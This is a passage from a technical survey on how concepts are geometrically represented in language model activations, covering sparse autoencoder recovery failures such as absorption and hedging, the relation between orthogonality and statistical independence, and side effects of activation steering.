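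To show this, Feucht and colleagues moved part of the activation from one prompt to another. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they moved results from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. At the position where the model computes the answer, a circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. So the circle represents the months in the question and the answer, but the model doesn't use it for the calculation in between.

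### Clusters and parallelograms among learned directions

In the autoencoders, words that occurred together had similar directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a language model, using about 16,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b. The researchers grouped the directions twice, once by how often they were active in the same 256-token block and once by the cosines between them. The two groupings agreed more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier also predicted a direction's co-occurrence group from the direction alone, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than for random directions. The directions in one group were mostly active on code and mathematics.

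The standard deviations show that the effect is not due to chance, but they don't measure its size, which can be small for individual pairs. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), sparse autoencoder directions for informal language that were active across several languages had an average cosine of 0.065 with each other, compared with an average absolute cosine of 0.015 with random directions. That is more than four times as large, but a cosine of 0.065 still corresponds to an angle within 4 degrees of a right angle.

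Li and colleagues also searched for parallelograms, such as the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. They found mostly noise among sparse autoencoder directions. In the model's activations for single words, unrelated properties such as word length distorted the parallelograms. The shapes became much clearer when they kept only the axes that best separated known relations, such as country and capital. Those axes are chosen to bring pairs with the same relation together, so some improvement was to be expected.

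Li and colleagues leave the cause of these structures open, but word statistics could explain both. Nava and Wyart describe a theory in which parallelograms arise when discrete attributes such as gender control which words occur together. Like the month circle, these parallelograms can survive the deletion of sentences from the text. Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment in which word analogies still worked after researchers removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen".

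A further complication is that a sparse autoencoder may merge concepts that often occur together, so its directions are not necessarily the model's own.

### Groups that share a subspace

Comparing directions two at a time does not reveal how they are organized as a whole. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, look for groups of concepts that share a subspace. They call interference *incidental* when unrelated concepts, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and *structural* when concepts share dimensions because they are related, as weekdays are.

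The main tool is the n × n table S from the bound on total overlap, which adds up the contributions of all concepts. Suppose rock, paper and scissors have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails have opposite directions on an axis perpendicular to it. In coordinates aligned with the plane and the axis, S has 1.5, 1.5 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies every vector in the plane by 1.5 and every vector on the axis by 2, so the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces, one for each game. Unlike the table of pairwise overlaps, S doesn't depend on the order in which we list the concepts. A rotation can put nonzero entries off the diagonal of S, but computing the eigenspaces still separates the two games.

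Ivanov and colleagues prove that if a layer uses its full capacity, each concept lies in one eigenspace of S. A layer uses its full capacity when the fractions of a dimension, D_i, add up to n, so the earlier bound D_i ≤ a_iᵀS⁻¹a_i must be an equality for every concept. This requires S to scale each a_i without turning it, which means that a_i lies in an eigenspace. Different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so concepts interfere only with others in the same eigenspace.

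In 3,200 training runs of the toy model with 1,024 concepts, the fractions added up to almost exactly n. Most directions lay in a single eigenspace, although some spread across several when concepts were very sparse. Nobody has yet shown that language models meet the capacity condition.

The eigenspaces also can't always separate the groups. Two triangles in perpendicular planes both have the eigenvalue 1.5, so they share one four-dimensional eigenspace. S also doesn't show whether interference is incidental or structural. Three independent concepts in the toy model form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors do here, so S is the same for both. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the geometry, such as how often the concepts occur together or how the model uses them.

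### Reading an overlap

A small angle between two concepts may come from co-occurrence, similar meaning, compression, or a combination of these. The evidence for each comes from different kinds of model.

| Source of the overlap | Does it need a crowded layer? | Small models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts help to reconstruct each other | Usually, though weight decay also favors it | Shown directly in autoencoders | Clusters and circles fit, but have other explanations |
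| Words appear in similar company | No | Derived and tested in word embeddings | Predicted shapes match for months, places and stars |
| Concepts are values of one quantity | No | Shown for addition and city maps | The weekday circle carries the day, but its origin is unclear |
| Unrelated concepts share scarce dimensions | Yes | Shown in the toy model | Hard to separate from the other causes |

If the overlap comes from concepts that usually occur together, readings are least reliable for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". In the twelve-month plane, suppose a text mentions December and July one unit more than average and the other months an average amount. The two months are 150 degrees apart, so the reading for December is (1 − 0.87)/6 = 0.02, although the true value is 1. July cancels 87% of December's contribution. If "Christmas" had the same vector as December, July would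 cancel the same share of its contribution.

A nonlinear decoder can't correct this error, because other texts produce the same activation. The plane stores only two numbers, so it can hold the usual seasonal patterns but not every combination of months. A wider layer could represent the exception if training gave "Christmas" a separate enough direction. In the bag-of-words network, the reading of 0.2 for "Christmas" alone shows that its direction was at least partly separate.

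The problem barely affects a probe's accuracy on ordinary text. If one in a thousand texts about Christmas is set in July, missing all of them lowers a Christmas probe's detection rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

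## Concepts recovered without labels by sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of means can only find concepts that someone has already labeled. A sparse autoencoder searches for concept directions using only the activations. It learns a large set of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

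Each learned direction belongs to a unit called a latent. An autoencoder with L latents works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a value for each latent, s_j = ReLU(e_j · (h − c) + t_j), where e_j is the latent's encoder direction and c and t_j are learned constants.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = c + s_1 w_1 + … + s_L w_L, where w_j is the latent's decoder direction and has length 1.
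3. Gradient descent adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the average of |h − ĥ|² + λ(s_1 + … + s_L).

The first term of this loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most latent values to 0. Some versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep the k largest values and set the rest to 0.

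The autoencoder has the same form as the additive model. If training worked perfectly, each w_j would be a representation direction a_i, each e_j a readout direction b_i, and each s_j a concept value z_i. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested finding concepts in superposition by putting the activations for many inputs in a table and factoring it into a sparse table of values and a table of directions. The number of directions can exceed n. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B include versions with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions.

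The encoder is still a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so it has the limits of any such readout. A separate problem is that the learned directions may not be the ones the model uses.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between recovering the concept values when the directions are known and recovering the directions themselves. The guarantees for sparse search cover only the first problem. Recovering the directions is harder because we can always mix the concept values invertibly and change the directions to compensate, leaving every activation the same.

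Suppose French is (1, 0) and dog is (0, 1), and an autoencoder has four latents along the diagonals, at (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and their opposites. In each opposite pair, one latent handles positive projections of an activation h onto the diagonal and the other handles negative ones, so together they return the full projection. The two diagonals are orthogonal, so the projections sum to h, and the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly even though none of its latents represents French or dog. Four latents along any other pair of orthogonal axes would reconstruct the activations equally well.

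Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this problem affects the whole family of methods. When concepts occur one at a time, an autoencoder has zero reconstruction error whenever it returns each concept's direction unchanged, whichever latents it uses. In a test with four known directions, they found a solution that had almost no error but whose latents matched none of the four.

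Training favors whichever of these solutions has the lowest sparsity penalty, which isn't always the true one. If French and dog each have value 1 when present, the true directions give a penalty of 1 when one concept is present and 2 when both are. The diagonal directions give a penalty of 1.41 in either case, so their average penalty is lower when both concepts occur in more than 41% of the inputs that contain at least one.

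With a spare latent, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty further. It can keep the French and dog latents for inputs with one concept and use a third latent, along (0.71, 0.71), for inputs with both. The penalty for those inputs then falls from 2 to 1.41, and the reconstruction stays perfect. This lowers the average penalty however rarely the two concepts occur together, and even if they are independent. An autoencoder with enough latents can therefore reduce its penalty by representing combinations of concepts as if they were single concepts.

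Training can also stop before it reaches a good solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two orthogonal concepts and two latents, where only one latent may be active at a time. One latent responds to both concepts and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other is never active. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error, although a perfect solution exists. Researchers commonly restart inactive latents to fix this. Doing so lowered the final loss of an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for Llama-3.1-8B, though a lower loss doesn't show that the directions are right.

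### When recovery is guaranteed

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that recovery works in the limit of extreme sparsity, where the probability of each concept approaches zero. The proof assumes that the concepts are independent, that no two directions have a positive overlap, and that the encoder and decoder use the same vectors. In this limit, the true directions become an optimal solution. If there are exactly as many latents as concepts, this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents. Almost every nonzero activation then contains a single concept and so lies along that concept's direction.

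Away from this limit, the values can be wrong even if the directions are right. In one of their examples, one concept has its own dimension and two others point in opposite directions along a second. If the values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept was the strongest but now appears weaker than the first, which was the weakest. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix many concepts, and report that this makes the latents easier to interpret. But no change to the loss can recover the original values here, because 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0.

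Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several concepts to be active at once. They prove that the data determine the directions approximately, up to their order and the splitting of one concept into several, under these conditions:

- Each activation contains at most a fixed small number of concepts.
- Each concept is reasonably strong when it is present.
- The directions of different concepts are nearly orthogonal.
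- For any two concepts, the share of the first one's occurrences that also contain the second is much smaller than 1/√N.

They also prove that one training method finds all the directions if the directions are random, each concept appears often enough, and there are enough latents. The method adjusts the constants t_j so that each latent is active on a chosen share of inputs.

The co-occurrence condition matters in practice. In a simulation with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, the share of directions recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. For a million concepts, the threshold would be 0.1%. "Christmas" surely accompanies "December" more often than that, and "animal" accompanies "mammal" every time. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, so violating them removes the guarantee of recovery but doesn't prove that recovery fails.

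Researchers can check whether the same directions appear when they retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders were the least consistent, and that autoencoders with the usual sparsity penalty were more consistent than the team's own method in three of four comparisons. Consistency is weak evidence that the directions are correct, because every run may contain the same error.

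Knowing some concept directions in advance can help an autoencoder recover the others. Tang and colleagues tie some latents to known directions, a method they call feature anchoring. On synthetic data with 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder recovered 87.6% of the concepts that were not anchored, compared with 84.9% without anchoring. With a plain ReLU autoencoder, anchoring raised the average cosine between a concept and its closest latent only from 0.21 to 0.25.

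The improvement looks much larger on CLIP's image activations, where the average cosine for a TopK autoencoder rose from 0.52 to 0.85. But the true directions there are unknown, so the test used the average activation for each class of image instead, and the anchors were also class averages. These averages all include whatever the images have in common, so an anchor for one class may also resemble the averages for others.

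### Absorption

Some recovery failures occur because concepts depend on one another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated one using four concepts with orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four directions perfectly.

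Chanin and colleagues then changed the data so that concept 1 occurred only when concept 0, the common one, was also present. The latent for concept 0 no longer responded when concept 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for concept 1 became a mixture of a_0 and a_1. The two independent concepts were unaffected. This failure is called absorption, because the latent for the specific concept takes over part of the role of the latent for the general concept.

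The sparsity penalty explains the change. An input that contains both concepts has a penalty of 2 with the true directions, but only 1.41 with a single latent along a_0 + a_1, scaled to length 1. The reconstruction is exact in both cases. The encoder can implement this with linear readouts. For example, a_0 − a_1 gives 1 when concept 0 occurs alone and 0 when both concepts are present.

In this solution, the two decoder directions are 45 degrees apart and the two encoder directions are 135 degrees apart, while the true directions are at a right angle.

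Apart from the independent concepts, the activations take only the values 0, a_0 and a_0 + a_1. We can describe them as "animal" with "mammal" sometimes added, or as two exclusive concepts, "animal that isn't a mammal" and "mammal". The activations alone can't show which description is right, so choosing between them requires evidence about how the model uses the activations.

Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S", but it is inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it contributes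 a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Removing latent 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers took the probe direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore uses the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

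### Hedging

An autoencoder with fewer latents than concepts mixes correlated concepts in a different way, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this with two concepts that have orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with one latent. The latent should represent the more common concept and ignore the other.

The difference of means predicts most of the results. If the latent is 1 exactly when concept 1 is present, this difference is also the decoder direction that minimizes squared error. Before scaling to length 1, it equals a_1 plus a multiple of a_2. The multiple is the frequency of concept 2 when concept 1 is present minus its frequency when concept 1 is absent.

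| How often concept 2 occurs with / without concept 1 | Predicted share of a_2 | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% (independent) | 0 | a_1 alone |
| 20% / 0% (concept 2 implies concept 1) | 0.2 | A positive share, about a quarter |
| 20% / 10% (positively correlated) | 0.1 | A positive share, but none with a strong sparsity penalty |
| 10% / 20% (anti-correlated) | −0.1 | A negative share, whatever the penalty |

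The share in the second row is larger than predicted because the encoder also responds to concept 2. If the same vector both encodes and decodes, with no constants or sparsity penalty, the error is smallest at a share of 0.24. A stronger penalty doesn't help in the second row, because concept 2 never activates the latent when concept 1 is absent. In the first row, the constant c contained the missing concept instead, as 0.2 times a_2.

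With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both directions in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases. When one concept implies the other, a second latent leads to absorption instead. So more latents reduce hedging but make absorption worse.

Neither failure requires superposition, since both occurred when the true directions were orthogonal and there were far more dimensions than concepts. When concepts are dependent, a sparsity penalty is enough to cause absorption, and having too few latents is enough to cause hedging.

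Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders, then training the original and enlarged versions on the same additional text. If an old latent contains part of a concept that a new latent takes over, the old decoder direction should move along the new one. The researchers measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Hedging was much stronger with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present with 65,536.

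One proposed repair for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group can't use the specific latents outside it, so its general latents have to respond to every case. But each inner group is a small autoencoder, which makes hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the weight of each group in the loss gives a better balance between absorption and hedging, although both problems remain.

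### Tests with thousands of known concepts

The examples with two or four concepts isolate causes but are far from realistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses activations generated from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can occur only with its parent, and weaker correlations exist throughout. On average, 34 concepts are active at once. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

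The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest concept, and is high only if the latent rarely misses the concept and rarely gives false alarms. The best autoencoder, a Matryoshka version, averaged about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labels, and the two averages don't cover exactly the same concepts, but the comparison still shows that most of what the autoencoders missed was linearly readable.

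Matryoshka autoencoders had the best directions but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores and directions, so their good result in Vompa's tests on Qwen3-4B may not reflect better directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied each property of the data:

- *Superposition.* They changed the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same concepts. With more superposition, most methods explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, while its directions and F1 scores got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it exploits chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.
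- *Correlation.* Stronger correlations increased the explained variance and slightly lowered the F1 scores, as hedging would predict.
- *Hierarchy.* Matryoshka autoencoders remained best at detecting concepts, and matching pursuit at reconstruction, when the depth of the hierarchy changed.

Since the data follow the additive model exactly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the autoencoders and their training for the failures. The result shows that an autoencoder can fail even when the linear representation hypothesis is true. The hypothesis may still be partly wrong for real models, which could add further errors.

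### New combinations of familiar concepts

Hedging and absorption depend on which concepts occur together in training, so an autoencoder may fail when the combinations change. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic concepts. Concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test data. A classifier then had to tell from the latents whether the value of concept 1 was above 0.5.

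Sparse search with the true directions was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, and the autoencoders did much worse. Replacing their encoder with sparse search while keeping their decoder directions barely helped, so the main problem was the directions they had learned. The lengths of the learned vectors were about right.

A classical method, which alternates between sparse search and updating the directions, did better on small problems. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine above 0.9 with the true ones. A TopK autoencoder reached 0.93 at this size, but other types scored as low as 0.33. With 5,000 concepts, neither the classical method nor any autoencoder averaged above about 0.35, although the task was still solvable with the true directions.

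On Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for probes on the raw activations. These tasks did not withhold any known combination of concepts, so they don't test the failure found in the synthetic data.

### Maps drawn from decoder cosines

Researchers often map a model's concepts by comparing the decoder directions of an autoencoder. The failures above can change this map even when the model stays the same. For example, absorption can turn a right angle between a general concept, such as "animal", and a specific one, such as "mammal", into 45 degrees. The cosine alone can't show whether absorption produced that angle or the model's own direction for "mammal" contains its direction for "animal", as Park and colleagues' theory of hierarchies predicts.

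Hedging adds smaller overlaps that can build up. Suppose two latents represent different concepts, and each decoder direction also includes the directions of the same ten other concepts, scaled by 0.2, because those ten have no latents of their own. If all twelve concept directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the dot product of the two decoder directions is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. Each has squared length 1.4, so their cosine is 0.4/1.4 = 0.29. Concepts that appear in similar contexts are likely to occur with the same concepts that lack latents, so their own latents can cluster even if the model gives them unrelated directions.

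Hedging weakens the evidence from *The Geometry of Concepts* that concepts that occur together have similar directions in Gemma-2-2b, because it would produce the same pattern. Comparing autoencoders of different sizes could help separate the two explanations, since a larger one should mix fewer concepts together. Overlaps that shrink as the autoencoder grows are more likely to come from hedging, although absorption can add new overlaps.

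A small cosine is also hard to interpret. The "short" latent is 83 degrees from the probe for "starts with S", so the two would look almost unrelated on a map, yet the latent supplies the first-letter information that the model uses for that word. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with nearly random directions score almost as well as ordinary ones on several standard evaluations, so good scores on those evaluations don't show that the directions are right.

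Groups of similar latents can still suggest what to test. Engels and colleagues used such groups to find that weekdays and months are arranged in circles.

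## Orthogonality, statistical independence and separate control

A map of decoder directions records only the angles between concepts. Researchers use these angles to judge whether two concepts' readings are uncorrelated, whether the readings are statistically independent, and whether someone can change one concept without changing the other. Independent readings are always uncorrelated, but no other implication among these three properties and orthogonality holds in general.

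### Four relations between two concepts

Let u and v be two directions, so that an activation h gives the readings u · h and v · h.

| Relation | Condition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions | u · v = 0 | The coordinates |
| Uncorrelated readings | uᵀ Cov(h) v = 0 | The network and the data |
| Independent readings | Knowing one reading doesn't change the probabilities for the other | The network and the data |
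| Separate control | Some intervention changes one concept and leaves the other as it was | The network, including its later layers |

Suppose the two coordinates of h are independent and follow normal distributions with variances 1 and 4. The readings along (1, 1) and (4, −1) have covariance 1 × 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) × 4 = 0. Because the readings are jointly normal, zero covariance implies that they are independent, even though their directions are only 59 degrees apart (cosine 0.51). The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but their readings have a correlation of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6.

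Steering by adding (1, 1) to the activation, however, raises the independent reading along (4, −1) by 3 and leaves the correlated reading along (1, −1) unchanged. To raise the reading along (1, 1) without changing the one along (4, −1), we would have to add a different vector, such as (1, 4).

Orthogonality and zero correlation coincide for every pair of directions only if Cov(h) is a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is after whitening the activations. Even then, uncorrelated readings may be dependent. For example, if h is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, readings along orthogonal directions are uncorrelated by symmetry. But the squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, so a reading of 0.9 along one axis limits the reading along any orthogonal axis to between −0.44 and 0.44.

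*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses the sphere to show that an image classifier's score can depend on a concept whose direction is orthogonal to the classifier's. It also gives a case where the score and the concept are independent although their directions are not orthogonal. The sphere is relevant to language models because many of them rescale activations to a fixed length before each layer. However, the dependence between coordinates on a sphere is tiny in high dimensions. In n dimensions, the squares of two coordinates have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −1 in a plane but only −0.0002 in 4,096 dimensions.

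Zero correlation implies independence for two yes/no concepts, but zero correlation between every pair of three concepts doesn't make all three jointly independent. Suppose half of all texts are in French and, independently, half are formal, and let the third concept be "the text is French or formal, but not both". Any two of these concepts are independent, yet any two determine the third. Comparing concepts in pairs, whether by angle or by correlation, can't detect this dependence.

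Statistical dependence between concepts in the data doesn't rule out controlling them separately either. In Guerner and colleagues' toy vocabulary, grammatical number could be inferred from the verb, but a model could still change the number coordinate alone.

### Partial orthogonality

Many concepts are related only through something they share. "Eggplant" and "tomato" have similar vectors, but we might consider them unrelated once we account for both being vegetables. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) expresses this idea geometrically. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given a set of vectors C if they become orthogonal after we subtract from each its projection onto the span of C.

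For example, let "vegetable" be (1, 0, 0), "eggplant" (1, 1, 0) and "tomato" (1, 0, 1). The eggplant and tomato vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Removing the vegetable component from both leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal.

Partial orthogonality satisfies the basic rules of conditional independence. For example, if a is independent of b and d together, it is independent of each. If we replace the dot product with a covariance, partial orthogonality becomes zero partial correlation, which for normal variables is the same as conditional independence.

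However, a vector orthogonal to two others is orthogonal to everything in their span, and statistical independence doesn't follow this rule. "Exactly one of 'French' and 'formal' is true" is independent of each concept separately but not of the two together. So no set of vectors can reproduce all the independence relations among these three concepts.

Superposition also causes a problem for Jiang and colleagues, who want to describe a word by its Markov boundary, a minimal set of other words that makes it partially orthogonal to all the rest. When vectors outnumber dimensions, a word's vector usually lies in the span of the others. A Markov boundary must then span the word's vector, so projecting out the boundary leaves the zero vector, which is orthogonal to everything. In n dimensions, any n linearly independent vectors would do this, even if they represent unrelated words, so "eggplant"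 could count as independent of "tomato" given a list of words that have nothing to do with vegetables.

They therefore require only that the remainders' cosines with the target's remainder average 0. In tests on CLIP's vectors for 49,815 words, sets chosen from ten candidates reduced this average to 0.008. Projecting out a category word also reduced the similarity between words in that category more than between words in other categories, except for food and drink. This supports the idea that category members share a component. It is weaker evidence for conditional independence, because large positive and negative cosines can average to 0.

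Jiang and colleagues also ask the reverse question, whether vectors can encode the independence relations of a given set of random variables. Encoding N mutually independent variables exactly takes N orthogonal vectors, and so N dimensions. An approximate encoding can use on the order of log N dimensions if each variable depends directly on only a few others, but the constant factor grows exponentially with the number of direct dependencies per variable.

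### Side effects of steering

Adding t times a_i to an activation changes the reading of concept j to

b_j · (h + t a_i) = b_j · h + t (b_j · a_i).

The side effect therefore depends on the readout direction of concept j, not on the angle between a_i and a_j. In the earlier example, the representation directions of "cat" and "happy" are 53 degrees apart, but b_happy is orthogonal to a_cat, so adding the cat direction doesn't change the happy reading.

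Adding one concept's representation direction can also change the probe reading for another concept, even when the two directions are orthogonal. For example, if French is at (1, 0), dog is at (0, 1) and question is at (0.6, 0.8), and the three concepts vary independently and by equal amounts, the least-squares probe for dog is (−0.24, 0.68). The probe is tilted away from the dog direction to reduce interference from questions, so adding the French direction lowers its reading by 0.24.

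When concepts outnumber dimensions, there are also many more small side effects. In the earlier example of 16,384 evenly spread directions, where the typical overlap is 0.0135, adding one direction with t = 20 typically shifts the projection on each of the others by 0.27.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of side effects so far. The study used difference-of-means vectors to steer three language models toward behaviors such as thoroughness and refusal, and another model scored the resulting texts for 67 behaviors on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. Random steering directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects.

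Many side effects of steering were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. A cosine can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever concept is steered, whereas b_j · a_i and b_i · a_j can differ. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. A small cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

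Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, obtained a similar result with seven behaviors in four models. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two steering vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of one on the other's behavior. The correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04. So the cosine weakly predicts the sign of a side effect but is almost no help in predicting its size.

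Some researchers have tried to remove side effects by making the steering vectors orthogonal. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that this removed the geometric overlap between personality vectors but hardly changed behavior. Judging by the formula, one reason may be that the procedure sets a_i · a_j to 0, not b_j · a_i.

A lack of data can also make separate control difficult. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), orthogonal vectors for warmth and sycophancy separated the two traits more clearly, but the training data still contained almost no warm answers that weren't sycophantic. Steering toward this combination moves the activation to a region where the examples provide little evidence about what the model will do.

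### Coupling in later layers

The formula for side effects covers only readings at the steered layer. Later layers can couple concepts even if b_j · a_i is 0 at the steered layer.

Suppose two concepts have orthogonal directions and values x and y, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x + y − 1). If y is 0, raising x from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0. If y is 1, the same change raises the output from 0 to 1. The effect of steering the first concept depends on the second, as it must in any network that detects combinations of concepts.

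Rescaling also couples concepts. If a layer divides each activation by its length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Steering by adding 5 to the first coordinate before the division gives (8, 4), which becomes (0.89, 0.45). The second concept's reading falls by almost half, although the steering vector is orthogonal to the second concept's direction.

Ong and colleagues accounted for later layers by learning, from ordinary text alone, a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers downstream from those at the steering layer. They predicted the effect of steering vector v_i on behavior j as r_j · W v_i, where r_j is a probe at the later layer. For steering vectors that weren't used to tune the method, these predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.35–0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14–0.28 for the ordinary cosine. For the effects it predicted to be largest, the method got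 the sign right 68–78% of the time.

Using the actual change in activation instead of the predicted one raised the correlation only in Gemma-3-12B, to 0.45, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes. A probe that recognizes a behavior in ordinary text can still be poor at predicting what the model does when steered.

### Training with an orthogonality penalty

Instead of correcting steering vectors afterward, researchers can train a model to use directions that overlap less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 latents, placed in the middle of Gemma 2 2B so that all information passes through it. They trained it to minimize

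|ĥ − h|/|h| + λ Σ (w_i · w_j)² over all pairs i < j,

with ĥ and w_i as before and λ now setting the strength of the overlap penalty. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen directions at each step. They then froze the decoder and adapted the rest of the model to it, using math problems for both stages.

Their theorem explains why less overlap should help. It considers a model that reads each concept by projecting onto its representation direction, and compares its output with the output that the true concept values would give. Suppose k randomly chosen concepts are active, with independent values of mean 0 and variance σ², and we raise one concept's value by δ. Averaged over concepts, the expected squared difference between the two output distributions is at most

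½ |A|² (N − 1) μ (kσ² + δ²),

where μ is the average squared overlap and |A| is the most by which the map from concepts to outputs can stretch a vector.

The earlier bound on total overlap implies that (N − 1)μ is at least N/n − 1, which is 27.4 for 65,536 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. With |A|, σ and δ all equal to 1 and the experiment's 20 active latents, the theorem's upper limit on the squared difference is at least 288, but two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about an intervention at this scale, though it does give a reason to reduce overlap.

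In the experiment, stronger penalties reduced the overlap, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, didn't change significantly. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about reconstruction, because Miller and colleagues had also adapted the model to the autoencoder. A drawback of the strictest penalty was that the autoencoder used only about two-thirds as many latents as it did without a penalty.

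One test of interventions used 12 latents for male first names and swapped one name for another in 30 math problems, for 3,960 combinations. With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Mathematical accuracy was about the same. In one case, after "Mike" was replaced with a latent that responds to aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem, which shows that later layers adapted the inserted concept to its context.

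The evidence that the rest of the answer was less disturbed is weaker. The share of the original answer's wording that remained in order after the swap rose from 76.3% without a penalty to 77.3% with the strictest one. It fell to 74.6% and 73.0% with the two intermediate penalties, even though the directions overlapped less than they did without a penalty. The test was also easy because a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. The results suggest that training can make some concepts easier to swap, but they don't show that the original Gemma had nearly orthogonal concepts.

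### Interference weights

Overlap affects a network's connections as well as its activations. If a weight matrix W connects two layers, the connection from concept i in the first to concept j in the second has strength b_j · W a_i, which researchers call a virtual weight. When concepts share dimensions, many virtual weights are nonzero only because their directions overlap. Anthropic researchers call these interference weights.

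The preliminary note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates interference weights with the original toy model. The model's task is to return each concept's value, so each concept should connect only to itself. When three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart, each connects to itself with a weight of 1, but also to each of the others with a weight of −0.5, which the task doesn't call for.

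Olah and colleagues give two ways to separate real weights from interference. The first is to compare each virtual weight with its ideal value, the value it would have if training could adjust every connection between concepts separately. The second is to remove a weight and measure how much the loss rises. If the loss doesn't rise, the weight is interference.

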